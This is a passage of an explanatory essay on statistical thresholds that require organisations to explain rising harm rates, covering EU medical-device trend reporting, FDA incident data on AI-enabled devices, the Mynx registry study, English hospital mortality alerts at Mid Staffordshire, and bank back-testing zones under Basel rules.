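$c$ is the count and $e$ is the expected number, the declared rate multiplied by the number of uses. The typical chance difference is again a square root, here the square root of $e$, or about 5.5. So z is 15 divided by 5.5, or about 2.7, which is significant. If nothing had changed, chance would produce 45 or more rashes about 0.6% of the time. Any count of 41 or more would be significant.

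The manufacturer must then decide whether an increase from 2 to 3 mild rashes per 1,000 uses matters. It might change the case for using a cosmetic patch, but would hardly change the case for one that delivers a strong painkiller to people with cancer. Unlike Maryland's rule, Article 88 leaves the minimum size of change to judgement.

An increase in severity can also require a report even if the number of incidents stays the same. The draft guidance gives the example of an eye device whose side effects worsen from irritation to scratches on the cornea. A manufacturer could test for this by declaring in advance what share of incidents it expects to be that severe.

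### Why it matters that the baseline comes first

A declared baseline doesn't require records of an earlier process, which Maryland's data on insurers' use of AI lack. It also makes the manufacturer state what it considers normal before it has a reason to explain away a bad result.

A regulator could likewise require insurers to state, with reasons, the denial rate they expect for each type of service before they start using a new review tool. Denials rose in the test of UnitedHealthcare's model, so under such a rule the company would have had to either declare a higher rate and defend it before any patient was affected, or declare the old rate and explain the rise later.

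An organisation might declare an expected rate high enough to avoid the trigger. Device makers have some reason not to, because a high declared rate of harm weakens their case that the device's benefits outweigh its risks, and doctors who read it may prefer a competitor's product. An insurer would face less pressure to keep its rate low, since few people choose a health plan by its expected denial rate for rehabilitation. To get the same effect, a regulator would probably have to publish the declared rates or reject unreasonable ones.

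Baselines can also go out of date. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers that discover a new type of side effect should analyse it, add it to their documentation with a stated frequency, and then monitor it. This is sensible, but the manufacturer first sets the "normal" rate for that side effect when patients are already experiencing it.

A harder problem is that the declared rate and the later count may come from different kinds of data. Researchers in a trial look for every rash, while customers who get a rash at home often don't tell the manufacturer. If the declared rate of 2 per 1,000 came from a trial and only one customer in five reports a rash, the manufacturer will hear of about 6 rashes per quarter, not 30. The true rate would have to grow almost sevenfold before the reports reached 41. A baseline only works if later monitoring counts events the same way. This is easier with insurance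 denials, because the insurer makes and records every one.

### The manufacturer chooses its own test

The draft guidance tells manufacturers to select the statistical techniques best suited to their data. This is reasonable, because a method that works for millions of sticking plasters would not work for a few hundred heart valves. But manufacturers have a reason to prefer a test that rarely requires a report, since a report can lead to a recall or a costly redesign. The table shows how the patch manufacturer's 45 rashes would have been assessed if it had made different choices beforehand.

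| Manufacturer's choice | Expected | Reported | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared rate of 2 per 1,000, three-month period | 30 | 45 | 2.7 | yes |
| One-month period | 10 | 15 | 1.6 | no |
| Comparison with the previous quarter's count | 30 | 45 | 1.7 | no |
| Declared rate of 3 per 1,000 | 45 | 45 | 0 | no |
| Cut-off of three standard errors | 30 | 45 | 2.7 | no |

Comparing with the previous quarter's count gives a lower z because both counts vary by chance, as in the Maryland test. A manufacturer could defend any of these choices. Factories have long used a cut-off of three standard errors for quality control, and a shorter period lets a manufacturer respond faster to a sudden large problem.

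The main safeguard is that the manufacturer must commit to a statistical test in advance, so it can't run five tests on the 45 rashes and keep the one that isn't significant. It can still choose a weak test at the start. For riskier devices, a notified body may catch this when it reviews the documentation, but the manufacturer selects and pays the notified body. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no such review.

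Authorities can question the method once they have a trend report, but a method that is too weak will not produce one. European Union law gives them another way to examine it. If a doctor or patient reports a suspected serious incident to an authority, and the manufacturer considers it an expected side effect that belongs in trend reporting, the manufacturer must submit an explanatory statement. An authority that disagrees can require a full incident report. Reports from doctors and patients can therefore expose a doubtful baseline, but only one case at a time.

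A regulator could do better by requiring manufacturers to state how large an increase their test is likely to detect. The three-month test in the example has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 3.1 rashes per 1,000. The one-month test has the same chance in any single month only if the rate rises to about 4.1 per 1,000, roughly double the declared rate. A notified body or a patients' group could judge those figures without knowing much about statistics. The same requirement would suit any trigger that lets the regulated organisation choose the method.

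### Incident reports in the United States

The United States relies mainly on individual reports. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

MAUDE does not record how many people used each device. Fifty reports of bleeding could mean one case in 1,000 uses or one in 100,000, and a doubling of reports could mean that the device became more dangerous, that its sales doubled or that a news story prompted people to report. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device* (Ahrari, Healy and colleagues, 2023) classified about a year of MAUDE reports on one device by type of failure, complication and treatment. Such work can show doctors how a device fails but not how often.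 A rate-based trigger therefore can't run on these data alone. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research, calls voluntary reporting inadequate for monitoring approved devices.

Reports about AI-enabled devices also often don't show whether the AI was involved. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that use AI or machine learning. They judged that 108 (25%) were potentially related to the AI and that 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell.

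*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 events involving machine-learning devices. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of them. Only 7% came from the way people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm. A manufacturer that tested only its algorithm would miss both kinds of problem.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues reviewed the reports for about 950 AI-enabled devices. They concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because its categories suit physical faults. A program can become less accurate without breaking, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients.

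Many of the worst errors are never reported. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may find it a year later and have no reason to suspect the software. To detect such misses, a monitor would have to compare the program's results with later diagnoses. Suppose a manufacturer declares that its program flags 90% of cancers, and a hospital finds that the program flagged 168 (84%) of the 200 patients whom doctors eventually diagnosed. The standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, so z is about −2.8. But if the hospital does further tests only on patients whom the program flagged, it will never find most of the missed cancers, and the program will look nearly perfect.

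The share of scans that the program flags is much easier to monitor, because hospitals can calculate it without knowing the diagnoses. If that share fell from 8% to 5% after a software update, a hospital would have good reason to ask the manufacturer for an explanation, although healthier patients could also be the cause. Each hospital would need to monitor its own share, because a manufacturer's worldwide total could hide a sharp fall at a single hospital with an unusual scanner.

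On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use. It asked which measures hospitals and manufacturers use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer evaluation and how they respond when performance declines. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The request proposed no requirements, and the FDA does not appear to have set a general threshold for AI-enabled devices since then. In Europe, makers of AI-enabled devices will also have monitoring duties under the EU AI Act, because negotiators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices within that law, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

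The need for monitoring is likely to grow as regulators let manufacturers change software after approval. The Commission's proposal would allow a notified body to agree in advance to a plan of specific changes, which the manufacturer could then make without further notice. Unless the manufacturer must declare a new rate with each change, the rate it declared for one version may be a poor guide to the next version's rate.

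### The Mynx study

A study of the Mynx shows how a comparison group can replace a declared baseline. Doctors who open a blocked heart artery often reach it through the large artery in the groin, and the Mynx is a device that seals the puncture afterward. A poor seal can cause bleeding, and some people already suspected that the Mynx led to more complications than other closure devices.

Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance Of Medical-Device Safety*, used a national registry in which US hospitals record these procedures whether or not anything goes wrong. The registry therefore supplied the number of patients, which MAUDE lacks. Software repeated the safety analysis as new records arrived.

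The researchers used propensity matching because doctors may choose different devices for different patients. Comparing all Mynx patients with all others would therefore have been misleading. They used each patient's characteristics to estimate the chance of receiving a Mynx, then compared Mynx patients with patients who had a similar estimated chance but received another closure device. If doctors had used the Mynx more often in frail patients, for example, the comparison group would have contained similarly frail patients. Matching can't correct for differences that the registry does not record, such as a surgeon's skill with a particular device.

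The study covered 73,124 patients who received the Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013, according to the American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017). Complications at the artery occurred in 1.2% of Mynx patients and 0.8% of matched patients, a relative risk of 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). That is roughly 4 extra complications per 1,000 Mynx patients, or about 300 in the study. The researchers found the same problems in a separate sample of 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015.

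A trial before sale would almost certainly have missed the Mynx's higher complication rate. With 500 patients in each group, researchers would expect about six complications with the Mynx and four with other devices, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need nearly 10,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The registry monitoring gave its first alerts within 12 months.

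The matched group also accounts for changes over time, because its patients are treated during the same period. If complications were becoming rarer for every device because doctors were improving, a fixed baseline that the manufacturer had declared years earlier would be too lenient. But a comparison group can't reveal a harm that all closure devices share. The method also needs a registry that covers most hospitals and records the right outcomes, and few products have one. *Comparative Safety of Aspiration Thrombectomy Catheters Utilizing Prospective, Active Surveillance* (Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, 2019) used the same heart registry to monitor catheters that remove blood clots.

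The Mynx monitoring was a research project, so its alerts did not oblige the manufacturer to explain anything. Its results appeared in a journal in early 2017, more than three years after the last patient in the main sample received the device. Article 88 does oblige manufacturers to explain, but it leaves the measuring to them.

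## Hospital mortality alerts in England

In 2007, a group at Imperial College London began writing to English hospitals where more patients were dying than expected. The national regulator followed up most of these alerts by asking the hospital to investigate and reply, whereas the researchers who monitored the Mynx could not make anyone explain their findings. The hospitals' replies are an unusually full record of what organisations say when asked to explain an outcome rate.

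Two scandals led to the system. In the 1990s, unusually many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and in 1999 the Bristol inquiry commissioned analyses from the Imperial group. The analyses confirmed serious concerns and showed that routine hospital records could help reveal poor care, according to *Evaluation of a national surveillance system for mortality alerts* (Aylin, Bottle and colleagues, 2018). The group also worked for the inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered patients over many years, testing whether a type of chart used in factory quality control could identify doctors with unusual numbers of deaths.

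The group then worked with a company called Dr Foster on a monitoring tool that hospitals could buy. Some of the hospitals with high death rates were not customers, so in 2007 the group began writing to any hospital trust that crossed a high threshold. (A trust is a public organisation that runs one or more hospitals.)

### Expected deaths

A hospital that admits many frail emergency patients will have more deaths than one that mostly does planned surgery, however good its care. Risk adjustment allows for this by estimating how many deaths a hospital's own patients would normally produce. The Imperial group used national records to estimate each patient's probability of dying from age, sex, other illnesses, deprivation, recent emergency admissions, whether the admission was an emergency and whether the patient was receiving palliative care. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number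 of deaths, and the standardised mortality ratio compares it with the actual number:

$$\text{standardised mortality ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\text{expected deaths}}$$

Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients with a 2% risk of dying, 50 with a 10% risk and 10 with a 40% risk. It should expect 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 deaths. If 14 patients die, its ratio is 127, which means 27% more deaths than expected.

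A regulator could account for changes in the mix of insurance requests in the same way, by estimating how many denials an insurer's particular requests would normally produce. This adjustment is weak because it depends on records that the hospital or insurer writes itself.

### The cumulative-sum chart

A yearly ratio can take many months to reveal a problem. A cumulative-sum chart instead keeps a running score that changes with every patient. Each death raises the score, each survival lowers it, and the chart gives an alert when the score reaches a set limit. The Imperial group used a version that Steiner and colleagues published in 2000, which takes each patient's risk into account. According to *Regulation and monitoring of hospital care in the English NHS* (2013), a set of slides, the group set it to detect a death rate twice the national one. In the usual form of the chart, it is the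 odds of death that double:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + W_t), \qquad W_t = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{2}{1+p_t} & \text{if patient } t \text{ dies} \\[6pt] -\ln(1+p_t) & \text{if patient } t \text{ survives} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_t$ is the score after patient $t$, starting from zero, and $p_t$ is that patient's expected risk of dying. $W_t$ measures how much better the outcome fits doubled odds of death than normal odds. A patient with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. Doubled odds of 2 to 9 give a risk of 18.2%, which makes a death 1.82 times as likely. If the patient dies, $W_t$ is therefore the natural logarithm of 1.82, or 0.60. The table covers six patients.

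| Patient | Expected risk | Outcome | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | survives | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | dies | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 40% | survives | −0.34 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2% | dies | +0.67 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2% | survives | −0.02 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 40% | dies | +0.36 | 1.27 |

The score rises most when a low-risk patient dies and falls most when a high-risk patient survives. It cannot fall below zero, so after the first patient it stays at zero instead of dropping to −0.10. Without this floor, a hospital with several good years would build up a negative score, and a sudden deterioration would have to cancel it out before the chart gave an alert.

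A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real increase in mortality. Suppose a hospital treats 500 patients a year, each with a 10% risk of death. With a limit of 3, the chart takes about 75 patients on average, or eight weeks, to detect a doubling of the odds of death, and it gives a false alarm about every 19 months. With a limit of 5, detection takes about 140 patients on average, or 15 weeks, and a false alarm occurs about every 14 years.

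The Imperial group set its limits so high that a hospital with average care had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any one patient group in a year. But it monitored about 135 trusts and 122 patient groups, such as people with sepsis or having a hip replacement. That makes more than 16,000 charts, so Imperial should still have expected about 16 false alarms a year.

### From the alert to the reply

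Between April 2007 and October 2016 the system produced 860 alerts, and the Imperial group sent 654 of them to hospitals (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018, *National hospital mortality surveillance system*). The group withheld the others, for example when it expected fewer than five deaths or had written about the same problem in the previous nine months. It typically sent the letters 15 weeks after the score crossed the limit.

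Each letter went to the trust's chief executive and gave the numbers of admissions, deaths and expected deaths, and the probability that chance had caused the alert. The group listed chance, poor data and unusual patients among the possible explanations, and stressed that it drew no conclusion about the cause. This was fair to hospitals, but it also gave them a list of innocent explanations.

The regulator, which was the Healthcare Commission until April 2009 and then the Care Quality Commission (CQC), received a copy of every alert. In the cases that Cecil and colleagues studied, CQC analysts spent about six weeks checking what they already knew about the trust, then either closed the case or asked the trust to investigate. The trust usually reviewed the records of a sample of patients, typically 24, and reported its findings. A panel of clinicians and analysts then decided whether to accept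 the trust's answer. Cases stayed open for a median of 23 weeks.

### Mid Staffordshire

Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust ran two hospitals, in Stafford and Cannock, for about 320,000 people. In April 2007 Dr Foster published the trust's mortality ratio for 2005/06, which was 127. The trust's ratio for the three years to 2006 was the fourth highest in England, according to the Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009).

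The trust set up a group to look into the deaths but put much of its effort into checking its coding, the process by which staff turn doctors' notes into standard codes. The coding was poor. Consultants had found that the trust under-recorded patients' other illnesses, which would make its patients look healthier than they were and lower the expected number of deaths. A later audit found that only 71.7% of main diagnoses had the right code, which put the trust in the worst quarter nationally. Poor coding was therefore a plausible explanation, and the trust gave it to Monitor, the regulator deciding whether to grant it more independence (Jarman, 2013). Monitor approved the trust in February 2008. By Jarman's account, the trust had by then viewed its own mortality alerts 847 times.

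The first alert letter, in July 2007, concerned operations on the small intestine. The Healthcare Commission asked for an explanation in August, and the chief executive promised a report. The Commission had to ask again in October, and in November it received a review based on four patients' records. It also asked about a second alert, on aneurysms, and received no response. By March 2008 the trust had set off seven alerts, four from Imperial and three from the Commission's own monitoring, and four more followed during the investigation. The Commission calculated that the chance of so many false alarms at one trust was below one in 1,000.

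The Commission then tested the coding explanation with figures that coding could not affect. Unadjusted death rates were also significantly high in all three years it examined. Deaths within 30 days of admission were high too, even counting those after discharge, so longer hospital stays for dying patients could not fully explain the trust's figures. Deaths after planned admissions were normal, which meant bad coding could explain the pattern only if it affected emergency patients alone. Among adults admitted as emergencies, deaths were 27% to 45% higher than expected. People in the area were healthier on average than the national population, which made sicker patients a less likely explanation.

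When the Commission opened its investigation in 2008, its head of investigations, Nigel Ellis, warned that a high rate "does not necessarily mean there are problems with safety" (Digital Health's *Data recording may explain trusts high death rate* (2008)). The investigators interviewed more than 300 people and found problems at almost every stage of emergency care. Receptionists with no clinical training assessed patients on arrival. Wards had too few nurses, and some nurses did not know how to read the heart monitors. Of the 103 patients and relatives who contacted the Commission, 99 were critical or described a bad experience.

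An organisation that investigates itself may find no problems because it does not look hard enough. The trust had also reviewed patients' records, and had generally concluded that the deaths were predictable and the care sound. The Commission's experts looked at the records of ten stroke patients who had died in the summer of 2007. They agreed that five of the deaths were to be expected, but thought the other five raised questions that the trust should have discussed and apparently had not.

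Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Six witnesses from the trust told him that poor recording would explain its mortality ratio of 127 (Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?*). The second inquiry, a public inquiry that reported in 2013, recommended that every hospital organisation monitor its outcomes in real time.

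The trust's explanation was hard to dismiss because it was partly true. A regulator can handle such explanations by recalculating the rate without the disputed data, as the Commission did and as CMS could do with denials for missing paperwork.

### Recoding and palliative care

*Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reported that in 2009, while the regulator was calling Mid Staffordshire "appalling", Dr Foster rated it the ninth safest hospital trust in England and one of the five most improved. Care may have improved after the investigation, but a trust can also improve its mortality ratio without changing how it treats patients.

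The most notorious way to lower the mortality ratio without preventing deaths is to code more patients as palliative, meaning that staff are keeping them comfortable rather than trying to cure them. Suppose a hospital has 50 expected deaths and 60 actual deaths, a ratio of 120. It recodes 40 patients as palliative, which raises their average predicted risk of dying from 20% to 50%. Expected deaths rise by 12 to 62, and the ratio falls to 97 with the same 60 deaths.

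English hospitals have coded a growing share of their dying patients as palliative since the mid-2000s. Some patients do come to hospital to die, and a hospital with a palliative ward would look dangerous if the model ignored this, so the rise does not prove gaming. A hospital that used to code too little will also improve its ratio by coding correctly. Aylin and colleagues cite a study that recalculated hospitals' ratios under different coding assumptions. Most ratios changed only modestly, with a few notable exceptions, particularly for palliative care. If every hospital codes more patients as palliative, yearly updates to the national model will gradually cancel the benefit, so the hospitals that gain most are those that increase their palliative coding more than the rest.

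Hospitals also changed their records after alerts. Aylin and colleagues compared the figures in 30 alert letters with the final data for the same patients. All 11 trusts with heart attack alerts had amended their records, as had the trusts in 17 of the 19 sepsis cases. One trust removed 60% of its deaths from the sepsis category. On average, though, recoding did not improve the trusts' results. Sepsis deaths fell by a median of 3.7%, but expected deaths fell by 15.6%, and the relative risk rose by 5%. Most of these hospitals were probably correcting mistakes, since deliberate manipulation would presumably have improved their results. A regulator can check the recoding by having outside coders re-read a sample of patient records.

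### What hospitals found when they looked

Cecil and colleagues reviewed the CQC's files on 204 alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The CQC had pursued 154 of them, and the table lists what the trusts involved concluded.

| Trust's conclusion | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Problems with care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems with coding only | 22 | 14% |
| No improvement needed | 17 | 11% |
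| Unusual patients | 3 | 2% |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Trusts found care that they could improve in 69% of cases, including slow antibiotics for infections and long waits to see a senior doctor. In 25% of cases they thought the failings might have affected whether patients lived. Trusts found coding problems in half of the cases, but they also found problems with care in 71% of those, so a coding problem is poor evidence that care was sound.

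The 69% figure does not show that alerts pick out worse hospitals, because reviewers can find something to improve in almost any hospital. Other research estimates that better care might have avoided around 5% of hospital deaths. At that rate, a reviewer who read the records of 24 randomly chosen deaths at an average hospital would have about a 71% chance of finding at least one such death. A proper test would have reviewers compare records from hospitals with and without alerts, without knowing which was which. Cecil and colleagues had no such comparison, and most of them worked in the group that ran the system, though they brought in two outside researchers and an independent advisory committee.

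Aylin and colleagues also found that hospitals with an alert had fewer nurses per bed than other hospitals and, in the same quarter as the alert, bed occupancy about 2 percentage points higher. These differences suggest that the alerts detect some real problems.

Trusts with repeated alerts for the same condition within a year reported problems with care in 52% of cases, compared with 75% for trusts with single alerts. Some repeat alerts may reflect a lasting feature of the patients that the model does not account for. The CQC was also less likely to pursue an alert when the trust had already had one for the same condition. This is risky because a trust that gave a poor answer the first time may avoid being questioned again. At Mid Staffordshire, the Commission became suspicious because alerts kept coming, although they were for different conditions.

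When the CQC closed its cases, 77% had an action plan that it had accepted. Of the 48 cases in which trusts had not found problems with care, 28 had a plan. Cecil and colleagues did not establish whether the trusts carried out their plans.

### Deaths after an alert

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* tracked mortality for nearly two years after 172 alerts. The relative risk of death rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert, fell by 61% over the next nine months, and reached the normal level within 18 months. The fall is so large that the alert letters may not have caused all of it.

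The letters probably did not cause most of the fall in excess deaths. Hospitals had on average 89% more deaths than expected in the patient group concerned in the three months up to an alert, and 29% more in the three months after it. About two thirds of the excess had therefore disappeared before most hospitals received the letter.

Regression to the mean probably explains much of the early fall. Extreme results are usually partly due to chance, which seldom repeats. Suppose 1,000 hospitals give identical care and each expects 20 deaths a year from some condition. About 22 of them will have 30 or more deaths by chance. The next year those 22 hospitals will average about 20 deaths, a fall of at least a third with no change in care. A hospital with a real problem can also cross the limit in an unlucky month, so deaths are likely to fall even after a justified alert.

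Alternatively, hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. About 70% of acute trusts used the commercial monitoring tool, and some that the researchers visited had acted before the letter came. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no comparison group, and its design assumed that hospitals would need nine months to respond.

Regulators can easily make the same mistake with other triggers and credit their intervention with all of the improvement that follows. If an insurer's denials jump and then fall after a regulator demands an explanation, some of the fall would have happened anyway. The regulator could estimate how much by checking how far denials fell after similar rises that narrowly missed the threshold.

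### The dispute over mortality ratios

Many statisticians doubt that mortality ratios reflect differences in the quality of care (Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*). Most of the criticism concerns ratios for whole hospitals, whereas each alert covers a single condition or procedure.

One objection is that avoidable deaths are too rare to explain the differences between hospitals. If 5 of every 100 expected deaths are avoidable, a hospital with 127 deaths for every 100 expected would need 32 of those 127 to be avoidable for poor care to explain the whole excess. Reviewers rarely find a share close to that. Hogan and colleagues reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 trusts and found no significant relationship between avoidable deaths and mortality ratios. Aylin and colleagues reply that the reviewers found only about three avoidable deaths per trust, too few to compare trusts reliably.

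Their best argument is that reading individual records can miss real harm. In one study, heart attack patients who waited more than 45 minutes for clot-dissolving drugs had 37% higher odds of dying than those who waited 30 minutes or less. No reviewer could tell which of the patients who waited longer would have survived with faster treatment, but as a group they were clearly more likely to die. Reviews of individual insurance denials have the same limit, because each denial may be defensible on its own even when an insurer has become stricter overall.

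A second objection is that risk adjustment can mislead. If one hospital admits people with minor problems as emergencies and another sends them home, the model still adds the same risk to both hospitals' emergency patients, so the first hospital appears to save more lives than it does. Mohammed and colleagues reported evidence of this bias in English data. Aylin and colleagues reply that the data appear to have included day patients by mistake, which would have distorted the comparison.

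Different methods can also give different results for the same hospital. CHKS, the firm that had reviewed Mid Staffordshire's coding, found that the trust was not unusual on the firm's own mortality measure, according to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013). After his first inquiry, Francis called for an independent group to examine how such statistics should be collected and published (Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010)).

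Newspapers made the argument worse by reporting that 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily at Mid Staffordshire. *Rigging the death rate*, in the London Review of Books, notes that it is not clear how they arrived at that total. A mortality ratio compares a hospital's deaths with the average for similar patients, so it can't show that any particular death was avoidable.

In 2013 a review led by Bruce Keogh inspected 14 trusts with high mortality, and 11 of them did badly enough to go into special measures, a form of close supervision. The review did not inspect trusts with low mortality ratios for comparison, so its results don't show how well the ratios identify poor care. A later CQC tool that combined 150 indicators into one score for each trust failed to predict the results of 103 inspections. The Imperial group suggests that such scores hide poor care in individual departments, as the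 insurers' overall denial rates hid their refusals of post-acute care.

### The system since 2016

The published evaluations of the alerts stop in October 2016. That year Aylin and colleagues surveyed 120 trusts that had received alerts, and 78 replied. The trusts valued the system overall and said they were willing to spend staff time on it. They tended to reject only one statement, that alerts were valid and reliable signals of problems with care.

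Hospitals still monitor a national ratio, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator. It counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge, and does not adjust for palliative care. A hospital therefore can't lower its ratio by coding more patients as palliative, but one that cares for many dying patients may look worse than it is.

Coding delays can also raise the ratio. The model cannot count a patient's illnesses until staff code them, so the expected number of deaths comes out too low. Dorset County Hospital's *Learning from Deaths Report Q4 2023 24* (2024) gave a ratio of 110.9, based on data five months old, and warned that the ratio might get worse because the coding department was short of staff. The warning may well be right, but it is close to what Mid Staffordshire told its regulators in 2007, and a regulator would need to check it in the same way.

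## Back-testing of bank risk models

Bank supervisors test a bank's risk model by counting the days on which the bank lost more than the model predicted. A bank with too many such days must justify its model or hold more capital, the money from its owners that absorbs losses. Mortality alerts for English hospitals also compared actual outcomes with a model's predictions, but they were used to check the hospital, which could respond by arguing that the model had misjudged its patients.

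The models estimate value at risk, the daily trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If a bank puts that figure at $50 million, it should lose more than $50 million on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is called an exception. Back-testing means comparing the daily estimates with the results that followed.

### The zones and the add-ons

In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, let banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need for trading. The requirement is a multiple of value at risk, normally three, so a bank that underestimates its risk can hold less capital. The Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) is meant to offset this incentive with a penalty. Every quarter, supervisors count the exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded value at risk,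 over the latest 250 trading days and raise the multiplier according to the count.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Needed to restore 99% coverage | Chance of this many or more with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | green | none | none | – |
| 5 | yellow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| 6 | yellow | 0.50 | 0.53 | 4.1% |
| 7 | yellow | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
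| 8 | yellow | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.4% |
| 9 | yellow | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | red | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03% |

The fourth column shows where the add-ons come from. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, a value at risk that covers 99% of days is about 13% larger than one that covers 98%. Raising the multiplier from 3 to 3.4 is also an increase of about 13%, so it brings the bank's capital back to roughly what a correct model would have required. Real markets produce more extreme days than the normal distribution does, and the Committee accepted that some banks might need larger increases.

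The fifth exception raises a bank's capital requirement far more than any other. If the bank's value-at-risk figures add up to $1 billion, the fifth exception adds $400 million to the requirement and the sixth adds another $100 million. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to cut its risk, or to argue that the next loss should not count.

A bank could avoid exceptions by overstating its value at risk, but it would then need more capital all year. An insurer that declared a high expected denial rate, as the previous sections imagined, would face no such deterrent. The capital rules do less to deter a bank from understating its risk. Suppose a bank's model estimates half the true value at risk and the bank ends up in the red zone. Its required capital will be 4 × 0.5 = 2 times the true value at risk, a third less than the 3 times required with a correct model. Supervisors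 therefore also need stronger powers, and they can order the bank to start improving its model immediately or, in severe cases, forbid its use.

### Why one threshold was not enough

If a model is correct and each day is independent of the others, the binomial distribution gives the probability of exactly $k$ exceptions in 250 days:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\; 0.99^{250-k}$$

For a correct model, which covers 99% of days, the probabilities of zero to four exceptions in a year are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so the model will show five or more exceptions in the remaining 10.8% of years. A model that covers only 98% of days produces twice as many exceptions on average, but it still has a 43.9% chance of showing four or fewer and staying in the green zone.

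| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a single threshold of seven exceptions, supervisors would wrongly reject a correct model 1.4% of the time, but 37.5% of the time they would accept a model that covers only 97% of days. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold in favor of three zones. Supervisors leave banks in the green zone alone, ask for more information in the yellow zone, where the count could come from a good model or a bad one, and presume that a model in the red zone is faulty. Maryland's law has one threshold, so a 10% rise in denials creates the same duty to explain as a 150% rise.

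A longer record would better distinguish good models from bad ones. Over 1,000 days, a threshold of 15 exceptions would flag a correct model about 8% of the time and miss a model with 98% coverage about 10% of the time. But a bank's positions and models change a great deal in four years, and a supervisor would have to wait that long for a full count.

### A fixed list of causes

Under the Committee's rules, a bank in the yellow zone faces the add-on unless it can show that its model is sound. The Committee also asked banks to record and explain every exception, and it sorted possible explanations into four groups that lead to different results.

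| Cause | Example | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | The bank records an overseas office's positions wrongly | Apply the add-on and make sure the bank reviews the model |
| Imprecise model | The model treats bonds of quite different lengths alike | Apply the add-on if the model is more prone to this than other banks' models |
| Bad luck or unexpected markets | Prices swing far more than past data suggested | Usually no add-on |
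| Trading within the day | The bank loses money on positions it opened after making the estimate | Consider the add-on, although the model may be sound |

The last group exists because value at risk describes the positions a bank holds at the end of a day, and traders start to change them the next morning. The Committee therefore urged banks to back-test against both the actual result and the hypothetical result if nobody had traded. The hypothetical result is the cleaner test of the model, while the actual result shows whether the bank's trading is riskier than its model implies.

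Maryland lets each insurer frame its own answer, whereas banks all sort their exceptions into the same groups by cause. A supervisor can therefore compare banks' answers, and both sides know in advance what each answer leads to. The supervisor can also check the stated cause. If a bank blames markets, other banks should have had exceptions on the same days. If one trading desk's model is faulty, back-testing each desk separately, as the Committee recommended, should trace the exceptions to that model.

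The drawback is that a bank can tell which explanation will raise its capital requirement least. Its staff would rather report an unexpected market move than an error in their own system, and many exceptions involve both. The Committee limited this problem by leaving the decision to the supervisor and by making the increase nearly automatic in the red zone, whatever the bank says.

An insurance regulator could write a similar list of causes, each with its own check: missing documents, a different mix of requests, changed coverage criteria, a new contractor, or new software. An insurer that ruled out software as a cause, for example, would have to report separate denial rates for reviewers who used it and reviewers who did not. The list would also need an "other" category, since nobody can foresee every cause.

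### March 2020

The binomial calculation assumes that exceptions are independent, and in March 2020 they were not. The Basel Committee has since replaced its 1996 document, but US rules still used the same zones and add-ons in early 2020 (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*). Nine of the largest US banks had a total of 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. Correct models in ordinary markets would have produced five or six in total.

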